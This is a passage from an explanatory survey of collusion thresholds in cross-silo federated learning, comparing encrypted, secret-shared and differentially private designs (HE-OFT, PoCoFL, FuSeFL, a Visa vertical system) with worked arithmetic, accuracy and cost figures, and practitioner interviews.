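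*HE-OFT* includes a proof of security against the server and up to $t-1$ passive data holders. These colluding parties learn the answers to their own queries and a few public facts, such as how many records each holder has. They cannot subtract their own contributions from a total, because nobody combines the adapters, and the shared head and the case counts stay encrypted. With ten data holders and $t = 10$, tolerating nine colluding holders therefore gives the tenth real protection, as it does in POSEIDON while the model stays encrypted. With $t = 6$, the server and six data holders could decrypt the shared head and each holder's separate upload.

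### What HE-OFT achieved, and at what cost

The experiments covered four text classification tasks and one image classification task. Each had ten data holders, most of which had many examples of a few classes and few or none of the rest.

| Task | Possible answers | One holder alone | HE-OFT | Same method, model decrypted | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 4 | 47.5% | 66.8% | 73.9% | 92.1% |
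| Types of question | 6 | 40.0% | 60.7% | 71.1% | 96.7% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 45.1% | 78.9% | 92.5% | 98.8% |
| Bank customers' requests | 77 | 24.9% | 68.6% | 76.0% | 92.3% |
| Images of objects | 100 | 19.7% | 75.5% | 78.4% | 89.3% |

HE-OFT was far more accurate than a data holder working alone. Decrypting the model would have let the holders share their adapters as well, which added 3 to 14 percentage points to accuracy. Pooling the data would have helped even more. The result for news topics is uncertain, because the shared head's accuracy ranged from 40% to 81% depending on how the examples happened to be divided.

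Combining the contributions takes a few seconds, but predictions are slow. On one processor core, a query took 7 minutes with four possible answers and 29 minutes with 100. The developers estimate that a graphics processor would shorten these times to between 1 and 4 minutes. Finding the highest score under encryption takes nearly all the time. With four possible answers, returning the scores themselves would take only 2.6 seconds, but 769 sets of scores would let a querier reconstruct the head exactly. If the querier gets only the answers, making a copy that agrees with the head 90% of the time takes between 12,000 and 200,000 queries.

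The threshold affects how many queries each data holder can safely make. For news topics, 12,000 queries were enough to make such a copy. Nine colluders would reach that number with about 1,300 queries each, and five would need 2,400 each. If $t$ were lowered from ten to six, the allowance would have to be safe against only five colluders, but six data holders working with the server could decrypt the head without any queries. A lower $t$ also makes an allowance harder to enforce, because a data holder could send its queries to different groups of decryptors, none of which would see them all.

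A copy of the head seems to reveal little about individual records. In one test, the developers gave an attacker the decrypted heads for three of the tasks, and it tried to tell which examples had been used in training. It scored between 0.49 and 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. They also tried the ratio of weight changes to bias changes that SRATTA exploits, but it didn't identify any record, even for answers that only one data holder had examples of. These tests used the merged heads, so they don't show what a coalition could learn by decrypting one holder's upload.

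All the HE-OFT measurements used $t = N$, which gives the strongest collusion threshold, but one offline data holder would have blocked every query. With a smaller $t$, different groups could answer different queries. The attack by Colin de Verdière and colleagues could then become a threat, because HE-OFT uses the same key-sharing scheme as MOSAIC-FL but keeps its keys from one query to the next. The data holders would need to renew their keys or hide their partial decryptions. Even with $t = N$, the security proof assumes more smudging noise than the tested software adds.

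### Why the server must be honest

*HE-OFT* also considers data holders that break the protocol. It proves that up to $t-1$ of them learn nothing more about an honest holder's data than their queries reveal. This result assumes that the server follows the protocol and that the data holders prove their messages are well formed, which the current system doesn't require.

They must also commit to their public values before seeing anyone else's. Otherwise, the last to publish can control the joint key. In the POSEIDON example, where arithmetic wrapped around at 100, A and B published 16 and 85, which add up to 1. If C waits, it can choose the secret key 20, whose public value is −7 × 20, or 60 after wrapping around. It then publishes 59, making the total 60. Everyone now encrypts with a joint public key whose ciphertexts C can decrypt alone. The others notice only when decryption fails, and by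 then C may have read their uploads.

No such precaution removes the need for an honest server. As in POSEIDON, a data holder can't tell from a ciphertext what it is helping to decrypt, so the server could pass off part of the encrypted head as the answer to a query. A data holder that decides by looking at the ciphertext can't treat real and false answers differently without breaking the encryption, so if it helps with the real ones, it will help with the false ones equally often. With only four possible answers, the whole head fits into one ciphertext, so a single false request could expose it.

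This argument applies to any system in which data holders decrypt whatever the server presents, so a higher $t$ doesn't help. Knowing where the ciphertext came from does help, and HE-OFT could establish this with either of two checks that it currently lacks. The server's calculation is deterministic, so a checker with the encrypted head and the encrypted query could repeat it and compare the two results bit by bit, though this would take minutes of computing for every query. Alternatively, the server could supply a cryptographic proof that it had calculated correctly.

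## Systems that divide trust among a few computing parties

In the systems described so far, the data holders protect their updates with their own masks or keys. They can instead hand the work to a few servers and trust those servers not to pool what they receive. SecureNN and FALCON work this way, which helps explain why they trained so much faster than POSEIDON.

### Splitting a number among three servers

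Each data holder splits every number into random shares and sends one share to each server. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have the updates 2, 4 and 6, and arithmetic wraps around at 100. A picks 37 and 81 at random, then chooses 84 as the third share so that the three add up to 202, which wraps around to 2. B and C do the same.

| Hospital | Update | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
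| A | 2 | 37 | 81 | 84 |
| B | 4 | 15 | 60 | 29 |
| C | 6 | 70 | 22 | 14 |
| Total | 12 | 22 | 63 | 27 |

Each server adds up its column and publishes the result. The three results add up to 112, which wraps around to 12, the sum of the updates. If servers 1 and 2 collude, they know A's shares 37 and 81, but the missing share could be any number, so A's update could be too.

The system keeps individual updates confidential even if two of its three servers collude. Data holders don't count towards this threshold, because they have no keys and no shares of each other's updates. Data holders who see the exact total can still subtract their own updates from it, as in any system. If all three servers collude, they can read every update without any data holder's help, however many hospitals take part.

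### Why multiplication needs an honest majority

Training a model on shares also requires multiplication. To multiply A's 2 by B's 4, the servers have to work out (37 + 81 + 84) × (15 + 60 + 29), which expands into nine products. Some of these, such as 37 × 60, combine shares that different servers hold, so no server can compute them alone.

Replicated secret sharing solves this by giving each server two of the three shares:

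| Server | Shares of 2 | Shares of 4 | Products it adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37, 81 | 15, 60 | 37×15 + 37×60 + 81×15 | 90 |
| 2 | 81, 84 | 60, 29 | 81×60 + 81×29 + 84×60 | 49 |
| 3 | 84, 37 | 29, 15 | 84×29 + 84×15 + 37×29 | 69 |

The results add up to 208, which wraps around to 8. Each server masks its result with a random number and passes it to a neighbour rather than publishing it. The masks cancel in the sum. Every server then has two of the three shares of the product and can continue computing with it.

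However, any two servers now have all three shares of everything, so the threshold falls to one. The scheme therefore assumes an honest majority, meaning that an adversary corrupts fewer than half of the servers. Shamir's scheme has the same limit. Its polynomials need degree $t$ to withstand $t$ colluding servers. Multiplying two of them gives a polynomial of degree $2t$, which takes $2t+1$ points to determine, so there must be at least $2t+1$ servers. Other protocols can withstand a corrupt majority, but they generally need more preparation.

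### Training on different facts about the same people

*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues at Visa Research, April 2026) uses three such servers. The system is for vertical federated learning, in which the data holders have different features of the same people. To detect fraud, for example, a bank could contribute account information and a card company could contribute transaction histories. Neither can compute a prediction or a gradient alone, so neither has a complete local update to mask or encrypt. Sometimes only one data holder has the correct answers, or labels. For example, an advertising platform knows what people browsed, but only the shop knows whether they bought anything.

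The data holders must first put their records in the same order. Jin and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and suggest private set intersection, a type of protocol that finds the people on both lists without revealing the rest. If the bank has customers 1, 3 and 4 and the card company has customers 3, 4 and 7, both learn that they share customers 3 and 4, so the bank finds out which of its customers have the card before training starts.

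Training then works like this:

1. Each data holder runs a local model on its own features, without encryption. In the tests, this turned each record into a list of 512 or 1,000 numbers.
2. The data holder splits these numbers into shares for the servers. The one with the labels splits those as well.
3. The servers join the lists and run the global model on them, still in shares. They compute a gradient for each record.
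4. They limit the size of each gradient, add the gradients up and add random noise. They generated this noise together in advance, so no server knows it.
5. They use the noisy total to update the global model. At the end of training, they combine their shares of the model and publish it.

The data holders carry out the first two steps only once if their local models stay fixed. They can also train their local models, in which case each holder receives a noisy gradient for part of its own model in every round and uses it to estimate how to adjust the rest.

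| Who | What they learn during training |
|---|---|
| One server | its own random-looking shares |
| A data holder with a fixed local model | nothing |
| A data holder that trains its local model | a noisy gradient for that model, every round |
| Two colluding servers | the numbers and label for every record, and every gradient without noise |

Jin and colleagues prove input privacy against a passive adversary that controls one server. The theorem doesn't cover a server that colludes with data holders, although such a coalition probably gains little, since data holders have no shares of each other's values. The paper describes the protection as all-or-nothing once more than one server colludes. The noise doesn't help against two colluding servers, because they can work out both the shared values and the noise. They wouldn't have the original features, but the numbers that local models compute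 from those features can also leak private information.

The paper justifies the passive assumption by arguing that an organisation that deviated from the protocol would risk more in lost reputation and legal penalties than it could gain. This argument, like TRUMPET's argument from liability, has little bearing on passive collusion.

### What the vertical system costs

In the tests, two data holders each had part of every image. One version of the system secretly shuffled the records before each pass through the data. Nobody then knew which records were in which batch, so the noise protected them better. These are the times and traffic for one batch of 128 images of everyday objects:

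| Version | Local network | Internet | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed local models, shuffled records | 14.9 s | 83.9 s | 474 MB |
| Fixed local models, no shuffling | 14.6 s | 82.6 s | 454 MB |
| Trained local models, no shuffling | 132.8 s | 686.6 s | 6,221 MB |

The paper's timings imply about 313 batches per pass, so 20 passes with fixed local models would take about 25 hours on a local network or six days over the internet. If the data holders also trained their local models, the 20 passes would take about ten days on a local network or 50 days over the internet. Jin and colleagues simulated both networks on one laptop, and their figures exclude the time the servers need to prepare random numbers in advance.

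The servers' own model had only one layer. The data holders ran the much larger local models, ResNet-18 image networks, without encryption. Jin and colleagues know of no system that has trained ResNet-18 entirely on shares.

With fixed local models and a fairly loose privacy setting, accuracy was between 70% and 74%, compared with 90% without protection. Also training the local models took eight to nine times as long and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. The loss of accuracy comes from limiting the gradients and adding noise, not from the secret sharing. Secret sharing lets the servers use less noise because they can add it to the total. In a longer test at the same privacy setting, accuracy was 73% when the servers added the noise and 24% when each data holder added noise before sending anything.

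### PoCoFL: all three aggregators must decrypt

Servers that only add updates don't need to multiply shares, so the threshold can be higher. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) describes a framework whose prototype splits a decryption key among three aggregators. The data holders encrypt their updates and the aggregators add the ciphertexts. All three aggregators must then contribute a partial decryption to reveal the total. Unlike two colluding servers in the Visa system, which can read everything, two colluding aggregators can't decrypt anything without the third.

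PoCoFL also tries to catch harmful updates while they are encrypted, a problem that POSEIDON left open. Each data holder attaches a zero-knowledge proof to its encrypted update. The proof shows, without revealing the update, that every value in it lies within an agreed range and that the update as a whole isn't too large. The aggregators also prove that their partial decryptions are correct. These checks work against participants that break the protocol, but a harmful update can still pass if it stays within the limits.

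With five data holders, each took 2.5 seconds to encrypt an update and prove that it was well formed. Aggregation took 31 seconds. All the parties ran on one machine, and these times exclude network delays.

The prototype depends on a trusted dealer that creates the key and hands out the shares. If the dealer kept a copy of the key, it could read every update alone. The framework's threat model also excludes collusion between dishonest data holders and the server. Data holders have no key shares, so they couldn't help two aggregators decrypt. But the system publishes the new model every round, so they can subtract their own updates or use an attack like SRATTA. Decryption requires all three aggregators, so it stops if one goes offline, the same trade-off as when data holders hold the keys.

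### FuSeFL: pairs of data holders train together

In *FuSeFL* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, 2025), the data holders do most of the computing. Two servers each hold one share of the global model, and the data holders train it in pairs in every round.

Suppose one of the model's weights is 12 and the two servers hold the shares 37 and 75. The first server sends 37 to hospital A, and the second sends 75 to hospital B, A's partner. A splits a patient's value of 2 into 61 and 41, keeps 61 and sends 41 to B. B splits its own data with A in the same way. The two hospitals train the model on these shares, and each returns its share of the updated model to one of the servers. Neither hospital sees the model or the other's data.

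The threat model rules out collusion between:

- the two servers, which could combine their shares to read the global model and each pair's update
- a server and a data holder, since the second server's 75 and A's 37 reveal the weight
- two data holders in the same pair, since A's 37 and B's 75 reveal it too.

Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini also require one server to be fully trusted. It chooses the pairs, which change every round, and carries the messages between partners so that they don't know each other's identity. To keep the total collusion risk low, it scores each possible pair on factors such as a common owner or industry.

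Anonymity may discourage two strangers from colluding, but it doesn't stop hospitals that have already agreed to compare what they receive. The paper treats collusion between members of different pairs as harmless, but in its workflow every pair receives the same two shares of the global model. A could add its 37 to the 75 that a hospital in another pair received to recover the global model. The servers could prevent this by splitting the model again for each pair, but the workflow doesn't include that step.

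This arrangement made training up to 13 times as fast as in AriaNN-FL, an earlier system in which one server trains with each data holder. The tests used small networks for recognising digits, with all the parties on one four-core machine.

### When the servers have something in common

Servers, like holders of key shares, may not fail independently. Suppose each of the three servers in the Visa system has an independent 1% chance of leaking its shares to the same attacker. The chance that at least two leak is then about 0.03%. If two of them are instead in the same cloud, and a breach with a 1% chance of happening would expose both, the chance rises to 1%, no better than with a single server.

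In *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025) argue that servers under one administrator or in one cloud datacentre "do not truly provide distributed trust". A malicious employee at the datacentre could read the memory of all the servers. If all the participants trust the same cloud company, it could do the computation without the cryptography.

However, keeping the servers far apart is slow and expensive. The Visa system took almost six times as long over the simulated internet connection as on a local network, and cloud companies charge for large transfers out of their networks. Liu and colleagues therefore propose placing the machines close together but under separate control.

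Supporters of these systems give several reasons to expect that separate operators won't collude. *P²RAG* (2026) cites a statement by Microsoft that collusion may be physically infeasible, too expensive, illegal or against the companies' business interests. Attackers who break into different servers may also be unable to coordinate. *Prism* (2021) adds that servers can be in different jurisdictions, which would make it harder for one court or government to obtain all the shares.

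These arguments are reasonable when separate companies run the servers, but they don't apply when one company runs two of them. Dividing the servers between departments still removes a single point of vulnerability and makes breaches easier to detect, according to *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023). This helps against an intruder in one department, but not against an order from management.

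*Silent Guardians* (2026) suggests renting the two servers from different cloud companies, neither of which needs to know about the other. This suits its protocol, in which the servers don't communicate, but the servers in the Visa system exchange hundreds of megabytes per batch. The customer who rents both servers may also be able to access both.

Technical measures can reduce the risk from a common operator. In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) propose secure hardware and an append-only log, which would let outsiders audit how a developer set up the servers. Signal, the messaging service, already combines secure hardware from different manufacturers in one of its systems, as HL7 Europe suggests for FLUTE. But Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from such hardware.

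Finding independent operators is the main obstacle for many developers. Kaviani, Tan and colleagues, in *Flock*, call the process "manual, lengthy, and expensive". The members of a cross-silo federation are already separate organisations, so three of them could run the servers. But if ten hospitals used the Visa system this way, two of the three hospitals running servers could collude to read the protected values of all ten. MELLODDY's masks, which only have to support addition, would withstand collusion between eight members and the server.

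## Noise in the released model when data holders collude

Encryption, masks and secret shares control who can read a result, but not what it reveals. SRATTA recovered training records from exact models that every data holder was entitled to see. Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise to the result, so it can protect even the last honest data holder when all the others collude. The noise makes the model less accurate, and withstanding more colluders reduces accuracy further.

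### What differential privacy promises

Let $M$ be a randomised procedure, such as training a model and adding noise to its weights. It is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

Neighbouring datasets differ in one protected unit, for example one patient's record. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and $\delta$ is zero, no result can be more than 35% more likely with the patient's record than without it. The limit rises to a factor of 2.7 when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and 22,000 when $\varepsilon$ is 10. The parameter $\delta$ is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails, typically one in 100,000.

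The noise limits what an attacker can learn but does not guarantee anonymity. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines for evaluating privacy claims, and gives the example of a software vendor that claims its product makes re-identification impossible.

The usual method is to limit how much one record can change a sum and then add noise from a bell curve. If one record can change the sum by at most $\Delta$, a standard theorem requires noise with a variance of at least

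$$\sigma^2 = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{1.25}{\delta}\right)\left(\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 .$$

With $\Delta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 16. Adding it to a sum over 10,000 records typically shifts the average by 0.0016. With 100 records the shift is 0.16, so a small federation loses far more accuracy for the same protection.

Anything computed from a differentially private result has the same protection, so people can query a noisy model without limit. But each further release from the same data adds to the privacy loss, and training may involve hundreds of rounds.

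### Protecting a record or a whole data holder

The protected unit can also be everything that one data holder contributes. Phone systems usually work this way because a phone's data belong to one person. For organisations, *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) argues for protecting individual records instead. Privacy laws typically concern the patients, customers or students rather than the hospital, bank or school, and the law may require an organisation to disclose that it takes part.

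Protecting a whole organisation also takes much more noise. Suppose five hospitals have 1,000 patients each, and no patient can change the sum by more than 1. A hospital can then change it by up to 1,000, so the noise must be 1,000 times as large as it would be to protect one patient. With the settings above, the average over all 5,000 patients would typically be off by about 3, which is more than any patient can contribute.

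Drug companies are harder to protect because some of their secrets concern the company itself. Protecting individual records can hide one molecule, but it may not hide a research programme that contributed hundreds of similar molecules.

In the design that Liu and colleagues prefer, each organisation chooses its own $\varepsilon$ and adds enough noise to protect its records before it sends anything. It doesn't have to trust the server or the other organisations, and colluders can't weaken its protection. Averaging the updates also cancels part of the noise. Without noise, training alone worked better than federated averaging on a dataset for recognising passing vehicles, but federated averaging could work better once every organisation added noise.

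### What collusion costs

Data holders can add less noise if they hide their individual updates with secure aggregation and share the noise needed for the sum. If the sum needs noise of variance $s$, each of $N$ data holders can add independent noise of variance $s/N$, because the variances of independent noises add up.

But $T$ colluding data holders know their own noise and can subtract it. That leaves the noise of the $N-T$ honest holders, with a variance of

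$$(N-T)\,\frac{s}{N} .$$

To keep a variance of $s$ against this coalition, every data holder must instead add $s/(N-T)$. The published sum then contains noise of variance $Ns/(N-T)$. For ten data holders:

| Colluders planned for, $T$ | Variance each holder adds | Variance in the published sum | Typical error in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $s/10$ | $s$ | 1 |
| 5 | $s/5$ | $2s$ | 1.4 |
| 9 | $s$ | $10s$ | 3.2 |

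The last column compares the standard deviation of the noise with the case of no colluders. Planning for nine colluders requires as much noise as having every holder add the full noise alone, so secure aggregation no longer reduces the noise.

In return, a threshold of $N-1$ now protects the one data holder who isn't colluding, even though everyone sees the result. Four of the five hospitals in the earlier example could work out the fifth's update, 10, from the exact total. With noise, they get 10 plus an error they can't remove.

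Underestimating the number of colluders does limited damage, unlike a leak of BatchCrypt's shared key. According to the noise formula, if ten holders plan for no colluders and choose an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, five colluders raise $\varepsilon$ to about 0.42 and nine raise it to about 0.95.

*Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (Heikkilä, Koskela and colleagues, 2020) combines this kind of shared noise with secure summation. Each data holder adds $s/(N-T-1)$, a rule taken from *Differentially Private Bayesian Learning on Distributed Data* (Heikkilä, Lagerspetz and colleagues, 2017). The rule matches the formula above if $T$ counts only the accomplices of a curious data holder. The extra 1 then accounts for the curious data holder itself, which can also subtract its own noise. For example, a coalition of five has four accomplices, so with ten data holders both formulas give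 $s/5$.

In the 2017 theorem, dropouts and accomplices count toward the same limit, because a holder that drops out adds no noise. A federation that sets this limit at four can therefore tolerate four accomplices, or three accomplices and one dropout. Colluders who secretly leave out their noise gain no more than those who add it and subtract it later, so this part of the protection doesn't depend on everyone following the protocol.

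Collusion can also weaken the protection that comes from choosing training batches at random. Each record needs less noise when nobody knows which records are in a batch. Suppose a federation has 10,000 records and draws batches of exactly 100, so each record has a 1% chance of selection. If colluders hold half the records and see that none of theirs are in the batch, they know that all 100 came from the honest half, where each record's chance is now 2%. Heikkilä and colleagues recommend selecting each record independently with a 1% chance instead. The batch size then varies, and colluders learn nothing about which other records were selected from knowing which of their own were.

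They tested their system on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of everyday objects, with a model that was about 75% accurate without privacy protection. With protection, its accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a noisy model trained by one trusted party with all the data. It was also much more accurate than when each participant protected its own data without secure summation, especially for $\varepsilon$ below 2. Distributing the noise therefore reduces accuracy very little compared with using a trusted party when few parties collude, but even the trusted party's noise lowers accuracy.

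### Encrypted training with noisy copies

Yıldırım and colleagues, whose October 2026 paper proposes decrypting noisy copies of an encrypted model, compared three ways to train:

- **Noise in every update.** Each data holder adds noise to its local model, and the server averages the results without encryption. The next round starts from this noisy average.
- **Encrypted training with inspections.** The server averages encrypted models. When the data holders want to inspect the result, the server adds noise to a copy and they decrypt it together. Training continues from the original, without the noise.
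- **Encrypted training with one release.** The server adds noise only to a copy of the finished model, which the data holders then decrypt.

In the main threat model, all but one of the data holders may collude with each other, but not with the server. The server adds the noise, so the colluders can't subtract it. They also can't subtract their own updates, because they can't read them in encrypted form.

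The encrypted methods therefore hide the honest holder's model better. Suppose five data holders with equally large datasets contribute to a round. If each adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to its own local model, the average has noise of variance $\sigma^2/5$, but four colluders can subtract their own noisy models and recover the fifth model with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. In the encrypted methods, the server adds noise of variance $\sigma^2/5$ to the average. Subtracting the colluders' models then leaves a fifth of the honest holder's model plus all of the server's noise. Multiplying by five to recover the full model increases the noise variance 25-fold, to $5\sigma^2$.

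The experiments used handwritten characters from 100 people, with five randomly chosen people contributing to each of 500 rounds. Each person was a separate data holder, and Yıldırım and colleagues expected one person's data to be harder to protect than that of a hospital with many patients. They report test loss, where lower is better. Assigning equal probability to each of the 62 possible characters would give a loss of about 4.1.

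| Training method | Noise, $\sigma$ | Test loss | Estimated $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in every update | 0.02 | 1.00 | 9.13 |
| Encrypted, inspected every round | 0.02 | 0.86 | 8.43 |
| Encrypted, one release | 0.02 | 0.86 | 6.02 |
| Noise in every update | 0.07 | 2.37 | 7.26 |
| Encrypted, one release | 0.07 | 1.09 | 4.32 |

Encrypted training did better on both measures. The difference in loss was larger with more noise, because noise in the updates accumulates over the rounds. Inspecting every round raised the estimated $\varepsilon$ from 6.02 to 8.43, so inspecting less often gives better protection.

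The values of $\varepsilon$ are estimates from attacks, not proven limits, so a better attacker might do more damage than they suggest. Yıldırım and colleagues trained 4,000 models and measured how well an attacker could tell which of two datasets the last data holder had used. Even an $\varepsilon$ of 4.32 allows some results to be 75 times more likely with one dataset than with the other, which is a weak guarantee by itself.

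The training also ran without encryption, because encrypting 4,000 runs would have taken far too long. In a separate simulation, the encryption's rounding errors and approximations slightly increased the loss in early rounds and had a negligible effect later.

### When the server colludes too

Yıldırım and colleagues assume that the server does not collude, because large, regulated organisations usually run servers, while data holders may be anonymous individuals. This distinction is reasonable for phones, but in a federation of hospitals the data holders are also large, regulated organisations, and one of them may run the server.

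If the server colludes, it can subtract its noise from a decrypted copy of the noisy model to reveal the exact one. Colluders who can also work out their own updates for that round can then isolate the honest holder's update. An appendix to the paper therefore extends the protocol to cover this case.

The extended protocol has all 100 data holders add noise at every inspection, whether or not they contributed to that round. If only the five contributors in each round added encrypted noise, the colluders would know all the noise in any round without the honest holder. They could then read the exact model, which might still contain traces of what the honest holder contributed earlier.

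To keep the total at $\sigma^2/5$, each adds noise of variance $\sigma^2/500$. If the other 99 collude, only the honest holder's noise is left. The table gives the variance that then protects its contribution in a round where it takes part:

| Method | Server doesn't collude | Server colludes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in every update | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| Encrypted, server adds the noise | $5\sigma^2$ | 0 |
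| Encrypted, all data holders add noise | $\sigma^2/20$ | $\sigma^2/20$ |

The extended protocol still prevents the coalition from recovering the exact update, and models that nobody decrypts stay confidential. Adding noise to every update protects the honest holder as well as before. But under the encrypted method, the noise variance on a contribution falls from five times that of this simpler method to a twentieth of it. Its protection is equally weak when 99 data holders collude without the server, since they know their own noise.

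Under the formula $s/(N-T)$ with $N = 100$ and $T = 99$, each data holder would have to add noise with 100 times the variance to restore the original $5\sigma^2$. This would multiply the standard deviation of the noise in the released model by ten. Yıldırım and colleagues ran no experiments with the extended protocol, so their accuracy results apply only when the server is not part of the coalition.

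### One person's records in several organisations

Protecting each record doesn't fully protect a patient who has visited several hospitals. *ULDP-FL* (Kato, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) shows how the guarantee weakens when one person has many records. In its example, an $\varepsilon$ of 2.85 for one record became 2,100 for a person with 32 records. This is a worst-case bound, not a measured leak, but an $\varepsilon$ that large provides no useful guarantee.

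The alternative from Kato and colleagues limits each person's total influence across all the organisations, however many records that person has. The organisations must first match their records to common user IDs, and the researchers assume that none of the organisations collude.

In *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*, Liu and Li (2026) ask how many organisations an attacker needs to identify someone. They first show that privacy losses add up in the usual way, so $k$ organisations that each use $\varepsilon$ have a combined loss of at most $k\varepsilon$. They then analyse a simple model to find when identification becomes possible, which the bound doesn't determine.

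In this model, one of $n$ people is the target. Each organisation holds everyone's answer to one yes-or-no question, and publishes the target's answer after flipping it with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the published answer is true 73% of the time. The attacker knows everyone's real answers and looks for the person whose answers best match the published ones.

Liu and Li prove that the number of organisations needed is on the order of

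$$k^* = \frac{\ln n}{I_1} \approx \frac{8 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $I_1$ is the information that one published answer gives about the target, and the approximation holds for small $\varepsilon$. Well below $k^*$, every method of identification is likely to fail. Above about $2k^*$, picking the best match almost always succeeds in a large population. In simulations, the attacker succeeded half the time at about $1.5k^*$.

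For 500 people, the exact formula gives these numbers:

| $\varepsilon$ | $k^*$ | Attacker succeeds about half the time at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 205 organisations | 308 |
| 1 | 56 organisations | 84 |
| 3 | 12 organisations | 19 |

Five or ten hospitals that each publish one such answer are therefore below the threshold. But a hospital that publishes answers to ten unrelated questions, each with its own $\varepsilon$, gives the attacker as much information as ten hospitals that each publish one.

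Another example shows that answers that are harmless separately can reveal information when combined. Suppose one organisation holds a random bit, and a second organisation holds the same bit if a patient is healthy or the opposite bit if the patient is ill. Neither bit alone reveals anything about the illness. If both organisations publish their bits with $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker who compares them can guess the diagnosis correctly 61% of the time instead of 50%.

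Liu and Li also prove that organisations using this kind of random flipping can't prevent identification above the threshold unless they coordinate. They only sketch a possible solution, in which organisations securely count how often they have released information about a person and add more noise as the count approaches $k^*$.

The experiments use artificial data with independent facts. The impossibility proof covers only random flipping and assumes that each organisation publishes its own answer. With secure aggregation, an outsider would see only the total, which is a different problem. When organisations do publish separately, the attacker doesn't need any of them to collude, so raising a collusion threshold wouldn't help.

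### Accuracy or protection after release

Designers of encrypted training often object that noise reduces accuracy too much for applications such as medicine and banking, and MELLODDY's researchers rejected noise for that reason. By contrast, Sav and colleagues describe POSEIDON's accuracy as on par with that of training without privacy protection.

Yıldırım and colleagues answer that encryption protects information only until it is decrypted, so a released model or its predictions still need protection. If the model stays encrypted after training, as POSEIDON allows, only the predictions still need it.

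In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) tried to detect autism from the brain scans of 871 people at 17 sites. Federated training scored 0.630 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When each site added noise to its updates, the score fell to 0.500. The noise also gave no useful protection, since its $\varepsilon$ was about 58.

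But the predictions of a model trained without noise also let an attacker tell who had been in the training data, with a score of about 0.71. The model itself scored only 0.61 at detecting autism. Encrypting the training would not have stopped this attack, because the attack used only the model's predictions. Adding noise to the predictions reduced the attacker's score to about 0.53, but in a related test it also reduced the accuracy of the sites' combined predictions almost to the level of guessing.

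This was a hard case for differential privacy because the sites averaged about 51 people each, the signal was already weak, and adding noise to a site's whole update reduces accuracy more than other ways of protecting individual patients. The CIFAR-10 results show that a model can remain useful despite the noise when there is far more data and the guarantee covers single records. A small federation may find that no amount of noise gives it both a useful model and a meaningful guarantee. It would then have to restrict who can use the model, or accept that if all but one of its members colluded, they could learn whatever the exact model reveals about the remaining member.

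## What participating organisations say they rely on

People who build and run federations say that the members rely mainly on contracts and a coordinator they all trust, and less on encryption and noise. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) reports on interviews with 21 people between May and September 2025. Ten worked for organisations that supply software or infrastructure, seven were researchers, and four worked for organisations with their own data, two in healthcare and two in finance. Much of what the study reports about hospitals and banks is therefore second-hand. Eleven of the 21 described systems already in use, and the others described earlier stages.

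### Contracts and a trusted coordinator

All 21 said that their projects took place within established relationships and under legal contracts. The contracts cover the training procedure, the data each member must provide, the use of the model and the penalties for violations. Kuo and colleagues point out that a contract gives the members "a legal means of retaliation" and enough trust to go ahead, but adds no defence against an attack.

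Every deployment also had one trusted coordinator, usually the data holder that led the consortium, which combined the models and handled tasks such as contracting and monitoring. If the data holders share a decryption key, as in BatchCrypt, a coordinator that is also a data holder has that key and could read every update without an accomplice. If the members use no encryption, any coordinator can do the same.

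Masks or a split key would prevent this, but they may not suit how members like to work. A cryptographer at a financial organisation told the interviewers that outside partners "really didn't want to have to talk to other clients", only to the coordinator. The coordinator can relay the messages that set up pairwise masks, but members then need a way to check that the keys they receive come from each other.

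### Why many do without encryption or noise

One interviewee, from a healthcare platform, said of privacy-enhancing technologies that "we're not really using those at the moment", because the platform's collaborations didn't require them. The platform reassured its clients by explaining that no data left their premises and by pointing to its accreditations and governance staff. Other interviewees were working on homomorphic encryption or differential privacy. One researcher said testing many privacy settings, including different values of $\varepsilon$, would give the most confidence.

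Two people from platforms mentioned homomorphic encryption mainly to say that it required too much computation to consider for training. That objection is fair for encrypting the whole of training, as POSEIDON does, but much weaker for encrypting only the sum of the updates, which made MOSAIC-FL's rounds on cancer data 5% longer. Another interviewee worked with dozens to low hundreds of records per institution and didn't expect computation to be a burden. Datasets that small take little computation to train on, but they also lose the most accuracy when noise is added.

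The low demand for encryption is weak evidence of how large the risk is. Interviewees also reported that many potential members didn't know what federated learning was, and that privacy and secure computation were hard to explain to doctors and IT staff. An organisation told only that its data stays on site has no reason to ask what its updates reveal.

Views differed even within one organisation. Some people liked federated learning because it might overcome regulatory limits on sharing data, while others resisted it because they cared about the purpose of those limits. Since every member's legal team has to approve a project, one such disagreement can hold up the whole federation. A finance interviewee expected that people would eventually be unwilling to trust any single party, and hoped that blockchains could help.

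### Who owns the model

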